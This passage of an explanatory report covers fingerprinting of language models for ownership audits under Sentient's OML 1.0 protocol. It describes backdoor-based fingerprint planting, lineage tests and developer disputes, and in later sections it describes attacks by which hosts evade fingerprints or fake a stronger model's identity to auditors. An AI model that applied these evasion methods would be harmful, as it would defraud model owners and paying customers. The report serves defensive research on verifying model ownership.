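Copies that a host passes on cause a different problem. Suppose a host gives its weights to another company, which starts a public service without signing anything or depositing collateral. Probing the new service reveals the original host's fingerprints, so under the white paper that host pays for the misuse. This gives hosts a good reason to guard their copies. It also punishes a host whose weights a hacker stole, while the company that profits from them loses nothing. Once the original host's collateral is gone, the protocol has no penalty left for anyone using that copy.

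The collateral also makes the weights less open. The weights are readable, but a student or a small charity can't simply download them from a public page. Under the protocol, they must first sign an agreement and find the money for the collateral. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) calls this "semi-open access" and leaves completely open access to a planned OML 2.0.

### What Sentient has put into use

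Sentient has released fingerprinted models and the software for making them. SourcePulse's *OML-1.0-Fingerprinting* describes the code as a tool for training fingerprints into language models, which covers part of step 2 in the protocol. A working system would also need to handle deposits, tokens, probes and disputes. The white paper left some of the details to a later version, including how provers receive their queries.

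Sentient made its first models of this kind, called Dobby, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. On Hugging Face, SentientAGI's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* has the tag "fingerprint" and lists Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which doesn't require hosts to request permission tokens. SentientAGI's smaller *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B* has the same tag and a public list of files.

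If everybody downloads the same set of files, each host can't have its own marked copy. The fingerprints could still show that a service runs Dobby or a model derived from it. Oh and colleagues describe this simpler use, in which all models in a family share fingerprints so the owners can claim a share of any descendants. But shared fingerprints can't show which host leaked a copy.

At least one commercial host has offered Dobby. Featherless' *Dobby Mini Unhinged Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) lists prices of $0.20 for input and $0.32 for output, presumably per million tokens. It names only the Llama 3.1 licence and doesn't mention permission tokens or collateral, though Featherless might have a private agreement with Sentient, as Cursor's host had with Moonshot.

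Dobby also seems to have few users. In March 2026, the collection page for SentientAGI's *Dobby-Unhinged* (2025) showed between 15 and 109 recent downloads for each of four small versions. Downloads don't measure queries, though, since a host can serve thousands of customers from one copy.

In a February press release, Sentient (2025) announced that 650,000 people had taken part in a marketing campaign offering NFTs, which are unique digital certificates recorded on a blockchain. Holders could later claim part-ownership of Dobby and some of its fingerprints. The participants were prospective owners, not hosts that had deposited collateral against unreported use.

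The payment system appears to have been unfinished well after that. Own Your Mind, a website that rates projects combining AI and cryptocurrency, reported in a profile available in April 2026 that Sentient's main network wasn't yet live and that the project had no revenue on the blockchain. Deposits and fee distribution were to start at a launch planned for the second quarter of that year. The site is a weak source, but its account fits the other evidence. Sentient doesn't appear to have announced that any host has deposited collateral under OML 1.0 or lost it after an audit.

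Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe OML 1.0 as "deployable today". Their experiments support this for the fingerprints, which they trained into a model with seven billion parameters in about an hour. They didn't test the protocol on hosts with their own money at stake, so the deterrent effect of collateral remains a prediction.

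## Identifying a model by planted fingerprints and by its weights

An audit under OML 1.0 works only if the host's copy still gives the secret responses and other models almost never do. If the suspect model is published, the owner can also compare its weights directly with those of the original, without fingerprints.

Researchers often call both methods fingerprinting. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls a fingerprint "invasive" if the owner trains it into the model and "intrinsic" if it comes from what the model already contains. Lineage tests use intrinsic features to find out whether one model descends from another. Text watermarks instead make a model slightly favour certain words, so that someone can later recognise a passage it wrote.

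### How training plants a fingerprint

Planting a fingerprint adapts a known technique, the backdoor attack, in which someone slips examples into a model's training data so that a secret trigger later produces an output of their choice. An owner can do this to its own model, with the secret query as the trigger.

The owner plants fingerprints by fine-tuning the model on pairs of queries and responses. Training reduces the loss, which for one pair is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right response. If the right response is "walnut" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. Once training raises that probability to 90%, the loss is 0.1.

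A model trained only to reduce this number would get worse at everything else. Cheng and colleagues therefore combine three terms:

total loss = a × task loss + b × average fingerprint loss + c × penalty for forgetting

The task loss measures performance on ordinary examples, and the owner chooses a, b and c. A larger b strengthens the fingerprints, while a larger a or c protects the model's other abilities. Weight averaging can limit forgetting by moving every weight part of the way back towards its original value after each training step. If a step moves a weight from 2.00 to 2.08 and the owner keeps a quarter of the change, the weight ends up at 2.02.

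The owner also has to decide what the queries look like. Strings of random words are unlike the model's normal input, so training it to respond to them in a set way hardly affects its other answers. But a host that knows the scheme can easily filter them out. To get natural queries, Cheng and colleagues had a Llama model write paragraphs and took the first 16 tokens of each. A host can't readily tell these from customers' messages, but they do more damage, because training a model to output "walnut" after a normal sentence about a lighthouse overrides a little of what it learned about ordinary English.

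Fingerprints that paired natural queries with random responses clearly lowered Mistral-7B's average score on six standard tests, almost regardless of how many Cheng and colleagues planted. With weight averaging, the score stayed close to the original for up to about 1,024 fingerprints.

### Survival after ordinary fine-tuning

Many hosts fine-tune a model for their own customers without meaning to remove anything. To imitate this, Cheng and colleagues trained their marked models for three passes over Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. They then counted the fingerprints that still worked:

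| Planted | Still working | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

The number of survivors keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Doubling the fingerprints from 4,096 to 8,192 adds only 122 working ones.

Planting more fingerprints can make an audit less effective, because a smaller share of them survives and the auditor doesn't know which ones. Suppose a host secretly runs 5% of its queries on the fingerprinted model and the auditor has time for 100 probes. With 256 planted fingerprints, nearly all survive and the host has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. With 8,192, only one in seven survives and the chance rises to 49%. Extra fingerprints help only if the auditor can send many more probes.

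### Fingerprints behind a system prompt

A host usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions about how to answer, to each customer's message, so the secret query reaches the model with other text around it. Cheng and colleagues tested ten system prompts on models with 1,024 fingerprints, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate. In the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, an average of only 47.1% of the fingerprints still worked.

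The effect varied widely between prompts. The pirate prompt left 66% working, but a prompt that told the model to respond only to queries about food left 4%. Prompts that added text after the query did the most harm, presumably because the model had learned to give the response directly after the query's last word.

Cheng and colleagues then planted the fingerprints again, this time wrapping the queries in a different set of prompts during training. Recognition on the original ten prompts rose to 98.1%, with at least 94% for every prompt and no loss in the model's test score. For the base version of Mistral-7B, which has no such instruction training, recognition rose from 61.9% to 98.7%, but the test score fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Stronger protection against forgetting brought the score back up to 0.50 but lowered recognition to 94.2%.

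These results are good for short instructions about tone or topic, but a commercial host may use a system prompt several pages long and may also have fine-tuned the model. Cheng and colleagues report the effects of system prompts and fine-tuning separately, so the share of fingerprints that survives both could be lower than the share that survived in either test.

### Planting thousands of natural-looking fingerprints

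Much of the damage comes from teaching the model nonsensical responses. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) instead uses responses that are unusual but sensible. Five of its seven authors list Sentient as an affiliation, so this is again partly a supplier testing its own product.

Suppose the query is "For breakfast she had toast and". The unmarked model might give "jam" a probability of 45%, "butter" 25% and "eggs" 12%. These add up to more than 80%, so the method rules them out as too likely. It then picks at random from the next three words, perhaps "honey", "tea" and "marmalade". Training the model to output "tea" takes a much smaller change than training it to output "walnut". Nasery and colleagues call the method Perinucleus sampling, because "nucleus" is the usual name for the set of most likely words.

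They planted 24,576 fingerprints of this kind in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) without a significant drop in performance. With natural queries and random responses, performance dropped badly beyond 256 fingerprints. When they planted 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca for two passes, over 60% survived, or about 4,900. With Cheng and colleagues' method, 1,171 of 8,192 survived, although that test used a different model and three passes.

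A comparison on the same model, with 1,024 fingerprints and natural queries, separates the effect of the responses from that of the measures against forgetting:

| Response | Measures against forgetting | Test score | Survived fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

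The measures against forgetting protect the model partly by weakening the fingerprints. An owner who needs reliable audits might accept a score three points lower to keep 97% of the fingerprints.

If a fingerprint's secret response is a sensible one, an innocent model may give it too. The chosen responses had an average probability of 1.4% in the unmarked Llama model. A host that runs this unmarked model, which it is free to do, and picks words at random according to their probabilities has about a 76% chance of giving at least one secret response in 100 probes. The rule in OML 1.0 that a single unreported match proves a violation would therefore be unsafe with these fingerprints. A platform could instead look at the share of unreported probes that match. The innocent host would match about one in 70, while a host hiding its use of the marked model would match most of them.

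Nasery and colleagues calculate how many matches an owner needs to claim a model as its own. If the owner sends M queries, picks each response from k candidates and requires more than m matches, then for any unrelated model:

chance of a false claim ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 100 queries and three candidates, a threshold of 50 matches gives at most a 0.4% chance of a false claim, and a threshold of 60 gives less than one in a million. A model that kept 77% of its fingerprints would normally pass either threshold. The formula assumes that the owner chose the responses at random and kept them secret.

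An owner that marks a separate copy for every host also has to repeat the training for each one. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) avoids this by using a second model to generate the changed weights from a text description. On the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 99% of the fingerprints worked. A result on such a small model is weak evidence that the method would work on one the size of Kimi K3.

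Cheng and colleagues suggest planting a rule instead of separate query-response pairs. The owner secretly labels some words red and others green, and the model gives one response if a query contains more green words than red ones and another if it doesn't. The owner could keep writing new queries as long as the host hadn't worked out the labels. Cheng and colleagues give no results for this proposal.

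### A lineage test with a known error rate

When a rival publishes its weights, a model's owner can check them for traces of that model. Almost any two language models resemble each other in some way, so the owner must know how much resemblance would arise by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that determines this exactly.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models started from independently chosen random weights. It is false if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other or if both descend from a third.

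The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. A hidden unit is one of the thousands of small calculations inside a layer, each with its own row of weights. Swapping units 7 and 12, along with their connections, would leave the model's answers exactly the same. The random starting weights don't favour any position, and the usual training methods treat all positions alike. Unit 7 in one model therefore has no special relationship to unit 7 in an independent model. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order, so unit 7 in a fine-tuned copy remains similar to unit 7 in the original.

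The test checks for this as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models, with one row of weights for each hidden unit.
2. Measure the similarity between every row of the first and every row of the second.
3. Pair off the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely the order of the partners agrees, using a rank correlation, and calculate how often chance alone would produce such close agreement. This is the layer's p-value.
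5. Combine the p-values from all layers into one.

If a layer had only five units, there would be 120 ways to match one model's units to the other's. All are equally likely if the models are independent, so the chance that every unit matches the one in the same position is 1 in 120. The chance of this happening in two layers is 1 in 14,400. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested have 32 such layers, each with far more than five units.

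An owner that accuses a developer only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse one independent model in 1,000. This holds however the accused developer trained its model, because the proof requires assumptions only about how one of the two models, such as the owner's own, was produced. But an owner that searches thousands of published models should expect a few false alarms at that threshold and ought to set a stricter one.

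Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an ancestor. For all 69, the p-value was too small for the software to represent, below about 10^−307. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. For pairs of independent models, the p-values were spread out as expected, with values such as 0.16, 0.36 and 0.60.

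They also applied it to Miqu-70B, which an anonymous user had uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. According to Xu and colleagues, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that Miqu was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The test showed that Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2.

### Shared data and architecture

Two developers who use the same published architecture and much of the same internet text can produce models that have similar weights on average and give similar answers, even if neither copied the other. A simple similarity score therefore can't show whether one model was derived from the other.

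Zhu and colleagues checked whether their test had the same weakness. They trained two models with the same dataset, architecture and method, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. At four points during training, the two main versions of the test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, so neither would have raised a false alarm.

If two laboratories ran the same public code with the same seed (the number that determines the "random" starting weights), their models could still fail the test even though neither laboratory had copied the other. Developers also usually set the weights in the normalisation layers, which keep numbers inside the model in a convenient range, to exactly 1 at the start rather than to random values. Similarity in those layers is therefore weak evidence of copying, as one of the disputes below shows.

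The exact test also requires that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has reordered the units afterwards. A second version works across different architectures by comparing how two connected parts of each layer line up. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 independent model pairs were distributed much like real p-values. It can also find copied parts, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2.

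Other lineage tests use a model's internal activity. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives a model a text and a version of it that contradicts itself, then records how the model's attention, the weight it puts on each earlier word, changes between the two. Attention changes in similar ways in models from the same family, so each family forms its own cluster when the results are plotted. The clusters help an investigator decide which models to examine, but the investigator can't tell from them alone how often an unrelated model would fall into the wrong cluster.

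Hosts and developers also compress models, which can interfere with a comparison. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on models after fine-tuning, merging, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantisation (storing them less precisely). Even two of the better methods, REEF and CREF, gave quite different scores to different pruned descendants. Another method, which compares parameters directly, didn't work on a common quantised format. A low similarity score may therefore mean only that the model is compressed.

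### When only the answers are visible

If a host doesn't publish its model's weights, an outsider can examine only the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues tested a baseline method that gives two models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next word. It failed to separate fine-tuned models from independently trained ones. CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models differed from each other. The two models that Zhu and colleagues had trained separately on the same data, which were still early in training, were closer to each other than Llama 2 was to any of its four descendants in the comparison.

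Nasery and colleagues mention more elaborate methods, such as training a classifier to recognise models by their answers and using an API to work out the size of a model's last layer. The layer size can rule a model out but can't identify it, because every model with the same architecture has the same size. For a hosted model, planted fingerprints give much stronger evidence, because an unrelated model is unlikely to give a long series of secret responses. But the owner must plant the fingerprints before releasing the weights.

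### Disputes between developers

In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V released it without properly crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it came from. Xu and colleagues report that after other developers publicly examined Llama3-V, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. Because of this admission, nobody had to decide how much similarity would prove that one model came from the other.

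In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) accused Huawei in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B while claiming to have trained it from scratch. They took four weight matrices from every layer, calculated how widely the values in each were spread, and plotted the spread against depth. They then compared the curves of different models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation and said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model.

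The similarity is striking, and Yoon and colleagues also found it in other parts of the two models. They showed that the curves persist in models with a known ancestor, including one that Alibaba had expanded as they suspected Huawei had done. But their method has no known error rate. It reduces each matrix to a single number, and curves with only a few dozen points can correlate strongly if they rise and fall at similar depths. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 is not far outside the range for models that share a developer and its methods. The result justified asking Huawei for its training records but didn't prove copying. Since both models are published, a test like Zhu and colleagues' could give a much clearer answer.

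A high similarity score can mislead, as a Korean dispute in January 2026 shows. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, compared Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, with GLM-4.5-Air, from China's Zhipu. KoreaTechDesk reported that the weights in the models' normalisation layers had a cosine similarity of 96.8%. Ko suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned the Chinese model. The accusation was serious because Upstage was developing Solar in a government programme for independent Korean models.

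Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the company had trained Solar from scratch and called the similarity a statistical illusion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Digital Today reported that Kim showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, and that he asked for an apology.

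A small example illustrates Kim's objection. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose one model has normalisation weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another has 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their patterns are exactly opposite, yet their similarity is 0.987 because all the numbers are close to 1. Subtracting each list's average first lowers the similarity to −1.

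Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* accepted this point. It explained that the shared average can inflate the score, which it gave as 0.99, and that such a score is meaningful only when compared with those of other pairs of models. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reported that the industry wanted a scientific system for checking such claims. The weakness of Ko's evidence didn't by itself prove that Upstage was right. The logs and checkpoints were stronger evidence for Upstage because they recorded how the model had developed.

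In July 2026, the American government accused Moonshot of stealing from an Anthropic model to build K3 through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot denies the accusation. China also rejected it and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quoted by Shen pointed to a lack of evidence (*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). In September, OpenAI made its own accusation of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

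Lineage tests on the weights can't settle whether K3 was distilled from Claude. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. Anthropic could download K3 and compare it with Claude, but finding no common ancestor would be consistent with both sides' accounts. The accusers would need other evidence, such as records of accounts that sent suspiciously large numbers of queries.

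### False claims of ownership

Like the dishonest platform discussed earlier, any owner could record a rival model's answers and present them as fingerprints it had planted. A judge who saw only the owner's list and the rival's answers couldn't tell this false claim from a genuine one.

The owner can rule out this suspicion by committing to its fingerprints in advance. Before releasing the model, it hashes each pair together with a long random number and publishes the hashes with a date. The hashes don't reveal the fingerprints. In a later dispute, the owner discloses a few pairs and their random numbers, and anyone can recalculate the hashes. If they match, the owner must have chosen those pairs before that date. The remaining fingerprints stay secret for future audits.

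A date alone isn't enough, because an owner could commit to the query "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", a pair that nearly every model would match. A judge should also send the queries to unrelated models and to the unmarked original. The owner should have to disclose pairs that the judge picks at random. Otherwise the owner could commit to a million guesses and show only the ones that happened to match.

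Chain & Hash, the method that Cheng and colleagues recommend against false claims, prevents the owner from choosing the responses. In a simple version, the owner hashes each query together with a secret number and the full list of queries, and the hash selects the response from a public list of 256 words. A cheat who has recorded a rival's answer to one query can try different secret numbers until the hash selects that answer, which takes about 256 attempts. Matching ten answers would take about 10^24 attempts. The cheat can't drop the queries that fail to match, because changing the list changes all the responses.

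This protection is weaker if the hash selects from only three sensible words, as it might with Perinucleus fingerprints. Matching ten answers would then take about 59,000 attempts, which a computer could make in well under a second. With 50 fingerprints, the number rises to about 7 × 10^23, so an owner that uses sensible responses needs to show many more fingerprints.

A thief could also plant its own fingerprints in a stolen model and claim to be the owner. Both parties' fingerprints would then work in the thief's copy, but only the real owner's would work in the original release. The real owner's claim would also be stronger if it had committed to its fingerprints before the thief did.

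A lineage test that compares two models' weights gives the same result whichever model came first. Someone could download a rival's weights, alter them slightly and present the result as an older model that the rival had copied. Two companies that both started from Llama would also fail a test of independence, even though neither had copied the other. To show who copied whom, a developer needs dated evidence, such as training checkpoints whose hashes it published during training.

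## Fingerprints against a host that wants to avoid payment

Many fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't intended to remove them, but a host that hides queries has a reason to try. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against such a host and defeated most of them. Four of the five researchers also worked on the OML paper, and three helped develop Perinucleus sampling, one of the schemes they defeated. The results are more credible than a supplier's usual tests because they count against the researchers' own work.

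### How the researchers tested ten schemes

The host in this study has the fingerprinted weights and sells access to the model. The owner can only send queries and read the answers. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the random choices behind the owner's fingerprints. It can change the weights and the way it runs the model. Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, because otherwise it could use that one instead.

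They measured success by the share of fingerprint queries that no longer identified the model. A host could score 100% by returning nonsense, so they also checked whether the model was still useful by comparing its average accuracy on four standard tests with its normal score. The tests cover following instructions, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. For these tests they used models without fingerprints, to exclude any damage the fingerprints had done. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly one to eight billion parameters. The fingerprinted versions carried 16 or 128 fingerprints.

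### Four weaknesses

Many schemes depend on an exact response. If the platform expects "walnut", a host can avoid detection by making its service return something else. The owner can instead look for the word anywhere in the answer. In one comparison, this cut the success of the simplest attack from 100% to 38%, but a more elaborate attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time. The looser check is also more likely to match an unrelated model.

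A host can also detect fingerprints through the model's overconfidence. Training makes a model assign much higher probability to a planted response than to its ordinary answers, so the host can identify suspicious answers and interfere with only those. Training the fingerprints less thoroughly doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning erases weak fingerprints.

Some schemes leave the weights unchanged and search for a string of characters that draws a peculiar response from one particular model. These strings look like gibberish, and a host can refuse them with almost no effect on its customers.

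Other schemes teach the model to prefer certain words when it writes about a chosen subject, such as health. No single answer has to match exactly, but the preference also appears in writing on other subjects, where a host can learn it. When Nasery and colleagues had one such model write texts that didn't start from the chosen subject, about 35% showed the pattern clearly.

| Scheme | What identifies the model | Evaded |
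| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructional fingerprints | A set reply to a coded message | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | A word selected by a hash | 100% |
| Perinucleus | An unusual but sensible word | 100% |
| Implicit fingerprints | A longer, natural-looking reply | 100% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase edited into the weights | 100% |
| MergePrint | A reply to gibberish, trained to survive merging | 100% |
| RoFL | A reply to gibberish, without changing the weights | 100% |
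| ProFLingo | A wrong answer after a gibberish prefix | 100% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about novels | 94% |
| Domain-specific watermark | A preference for certain words | 65% |

According to the abstract, the attacks bypass authentication "completely" for all ten schemes, but the researchers' summary of results shows this for eight. Some of the 100% figures also depend on strict matching. When the owner looked for the response anywhere in the answer, the attacks evaded 95% of Chain & Hash fingerprints and about 90% of FPEdit's. When the owner asked each EditMF question in four wordings and accepted a single correct answer, about 30% of the fingerprints in a Llama model still worked.

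The attacked models remained useful. Evading Instructional, Chain & Hash, and Perinucleus fingerprints reduced accuracy by less than 6%, and refusing gibberish barely reduced it. Evading FPEdit reduced accuracy by about 10%.

The watermark was more useful than the 65% figure suggests, because an owner who considered 100 answers together could still identify the model with near certainty. The researchers counted an answer as identified if its pattern was so strong that unmarked text would match it less than 1% of the time. After the attack, 35 answers in 100 still met this standard, compared with about one in 100 for an unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries strengthen the test, but warn that they may also reveal which subject the owner is testing.

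### What this does to deterrence

In the earlier example, a host owed $1,000 in fees between probes, and its collateral had to cover $1,000 divided by s, the share of fingerprints that still work. That comes to about $16,700 if 6% work, as with EditMF, and no amount is enough if none work.

Tests with so few fingerprints can't show that s is exactly zero. If all 16 fail, up to 17% of such fingerprints might still work (at 95% confidence), and the collateral would have to be at least $5,900. If all 128 fail, up to 2.3% might still work, and the collateral would have to be at least $43,000. But an owner can't count on any of them working, because fingerprints in the same scheme share the same weakness and tend to fail together.

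Audits could still catch careless hosts. A host that deliberately suppresses fingerprints needs software to do it and staff who know about it, and the software or the staff's testimony could later serve as evidence of fraud.

Nasery and colleagues recommend that queries look like ordinary customers' messages and that planted responses not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise owners not to rely on exact memorised wording and to make fingerprints independent, so that a host can't use one to discover the rest or find them by prompting the model. Cheng and colleagues' idea of planting a rule about red and green words conflicts with the advice on independence, since every fingerprint would depend on the same rule. Nasery and colleagues tested only chat models, not models that reason at length or use tools.

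### Hosts with several marked copies

OML 1.0 gives every host a copy of the model with its own fingerprints. Hosts that pool their copies can compare the answers, which are similar for an ordinary question, but only one copy gives the planted response to a fingerprint query. Cheng and colleagues analyse two strategies, in which the colluding hosts either answer only when all their copies agree or give the answer that most copies give. Under either strategy, the auditor never receives a response that only one copy gives.

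The proposed defence plants each fingerprint in many copies. Suppose there are 900 copies and two of them collude. The owner sorts the copies into three groups of 300 and makes three fingerprints, planting each in every copy outside one of the groups. The two colluding copies fall in at most two groups, so at least one group contains neither. Both contain the fingerprint that the owner left out of that group, so they give the same response, the auditor sees it, and the owner can clear those 300 hosts. The owner then divides the other 600 copies into three groups and repeats the process. For K colluding copies out of N, this takes at most K(K + 1) log₂ N fingerprints, or 59 in the example.

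However, the owner must plant all the fingerprints before distributing the copies, when it can't yet know which hosts it will clear. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the copies at random many times in advance. They prove that the owner can identify all the colluding copies, with a chance δ of failure, using a number of fingerprints on the order of

(K² log N + K⁴ log K) × log(1/δ)

If the hosts use majority voting, the same number of fingerprints covers up to 2K − 1 colluding copies. The formula leaves out a constant, so it shows only how the requirement grows. For 1,000 copies, the part in brackets is about 39 with two colluders and 23,700 with ten. For a million copies, the figure for ten colluders is only about 690 higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest ten as an example of a small coalition. Even before the formula's other factors are included, a coalition of that size requires about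 as many fingerprints as researchers planted in Llama 3.1 with Perinucleus sampling.

In the general case, colluding hosts can answer however they like when their copies disagree, for example by choosing a different copy each time. No set of fingerprints can then identify them with certainty. Cheng and colleagues' solution gives every possible group of K copies its own fingerprints and finds at least one colluder with high probability. It needs on the order of

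(number of possible groups) × K × log(N/δ)

fingerprints. With 100 copies and three colluders, there are 161,700 possible groups, and a 1% chance of failure requires about 4.5 million fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues call such numbers prohibitive, though they expect that a better method exists.

Both proofs assume that the host will output a response that every colluding copy gives. That assumption fails if the host also suppresses fingerprints, as in the study of ten schemes.

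Running several copies is expensive, though. In the earlier example of a million queries to Kimi K3, the host spent $7,000 on computing and networks and owed Moonshot $3,150, so running a second copy to avoid the fee would cost more than paying it. Collusion makes more sense for a small model with a high fee.

Other researchers have tested defences on image models. In *BlackCATT* (2026), several parties jointly train an image classifier. The owner could probably still identify those who leaked it when up to three or four of them colluded, depending on the dataset. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes marks that make a model unusable if hosts merge their copies. Hosts might avoid this by keeping the copies separate and comparing their outputs.

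*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers hosts that combine marked models and tests attacks on three of the ten schemes. It notes that the models may come from different owners who use different schemes. Cheng and colleagues' defence depends on planting the same fingerprints across the copies, so it wouldn't work in that case unless the owners cooperated.

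### Training a replacement on the answers

A host can also distil the licensed model by training another model on its answers. Because the host has readable weights, it can generate as many answers as its processors allow, without an account that the owner could close. Even if the host reports and pays for every one of these queries, it owes nothing for using the new model afterwards unless the licence also covers distilled models.

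Cheng and colleagues concede that distillation may remove fingerprints, and they considered the existing marks that survive it too immature for models that generate text. Newer methods look for broader patterns of behaviour that a distilled model might pick up. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its answers on a chosen subject in a secret way, then looks for that organisation in answers to ordinary questions. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses questions with a limited set of answers, chosen to separate its descendants from unrelated models. It sets limits on how far a derived model's answers may differ from the original's, and on how closely an unrelated model's answers may match them. Those limits assume that a derived model still behaves much like the original, which may not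 be true of a model trained only on the original's answers.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) presents a way to adjust the original model's word selection to favour words that will leave the most detectable trace in a student model trained on its output. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality. The method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but a host with readable weights controls word selection and can leave this step out.

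### Imitating another model's fingerprint

Some auditors recognise a model by its general way of answering. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a service can fool them by fine-tuning a weak model to imitate a stronger one. The service knows the kinds of question the auditor asks and how the auditor judges the answers, but not the exact questions. With the paper's method, GhostPrint, weak models consistently passed representative audits while staying useful for ordinary work, even when the auditor's questions and methods changed over time.

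The mathematics explains why this is possible even though a small model can't fully reproduce a large one. Zhang and colleagues compare one layer of each model. The rank of a layer's weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act on its input. Let the strong layer have rank k₁ and the weak one k₂, and let the cheap fine-tuning add at most r. If r is smaller than k₁ − k₂, some difference must remain:

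total squared difference ≥ (k₁ − k₂ − r) × σ²

Here σ is the smallest non-zero strength with which the two original layers differ in any direction. With ranks of 4,000 and 2,000 and an adapter of rank 64, the bound is 1,936σ². An auditor with unlimited, varied questions could find that difference, but if the questions vary in only 64 directions, the adapter can correct the layer for all of them. The proof covers only one layer, so it illustrates the risk for whole models but doesn't measure it.

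Customers have the most to lose from imitation, because they might pay for K3 and get something cheaper. A resemblance in style isn't enough evidence for an owner to take a host's collateral, since the host may be running a different model that imitates the owner's. Secret planted responses are harder to imitate, because the imitator would have to know the queries that produce them.

### Schemes designed for hostile hosts

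*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint designed to work even when a thief controls everything about how the stolen model runs. A trusted authority issues a secret key, which determines an encoder. This small program turns a sentence into a string of code, and the owner trains the model to turn such strings back into the original sentences. The encoder isn't stored in the weights, so the thief can't find it there. In a dispute, a judge sends the model an encoded sentence and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. An error-correcting code helps the judge recover the sentence even if the thief has altered the answer.

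In Xiong and colleagues' tests, iSeal identified all 12 models under more than ten attacks, while the older schemes' success rates fell as low as zero. iSeal lowered a Llama 2 model's score on a language test from 60% to 59%, but lowered Mistral-7B's from 64% to 55%. It avoids exact matching, but its coded queries don't look like normal messages. The main experiments didn't include a host that refuses unusual queries, although that kind of attack defeated three of the schemes in Nasery and colleagues' study. The security proof assumes a linear encoder and a thief who sees only a limited number of examples, but anyone with enough examples can generally work out a linear function.

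*CTCC* (2025) uses natural-looking queries, each spread over two messages that contradict each other. For example, a user says they don't like drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles of it. The model then gives a secret response. The owner can keep writing new contradictions, so unlike an OML 1.0 auditor, it doesn't run out of queries. When the developers altered 10% of the input, about 80% of the queries still worked. But every contradiction produces the same response, so a host that learned it from one audit could watch for it in later ones.

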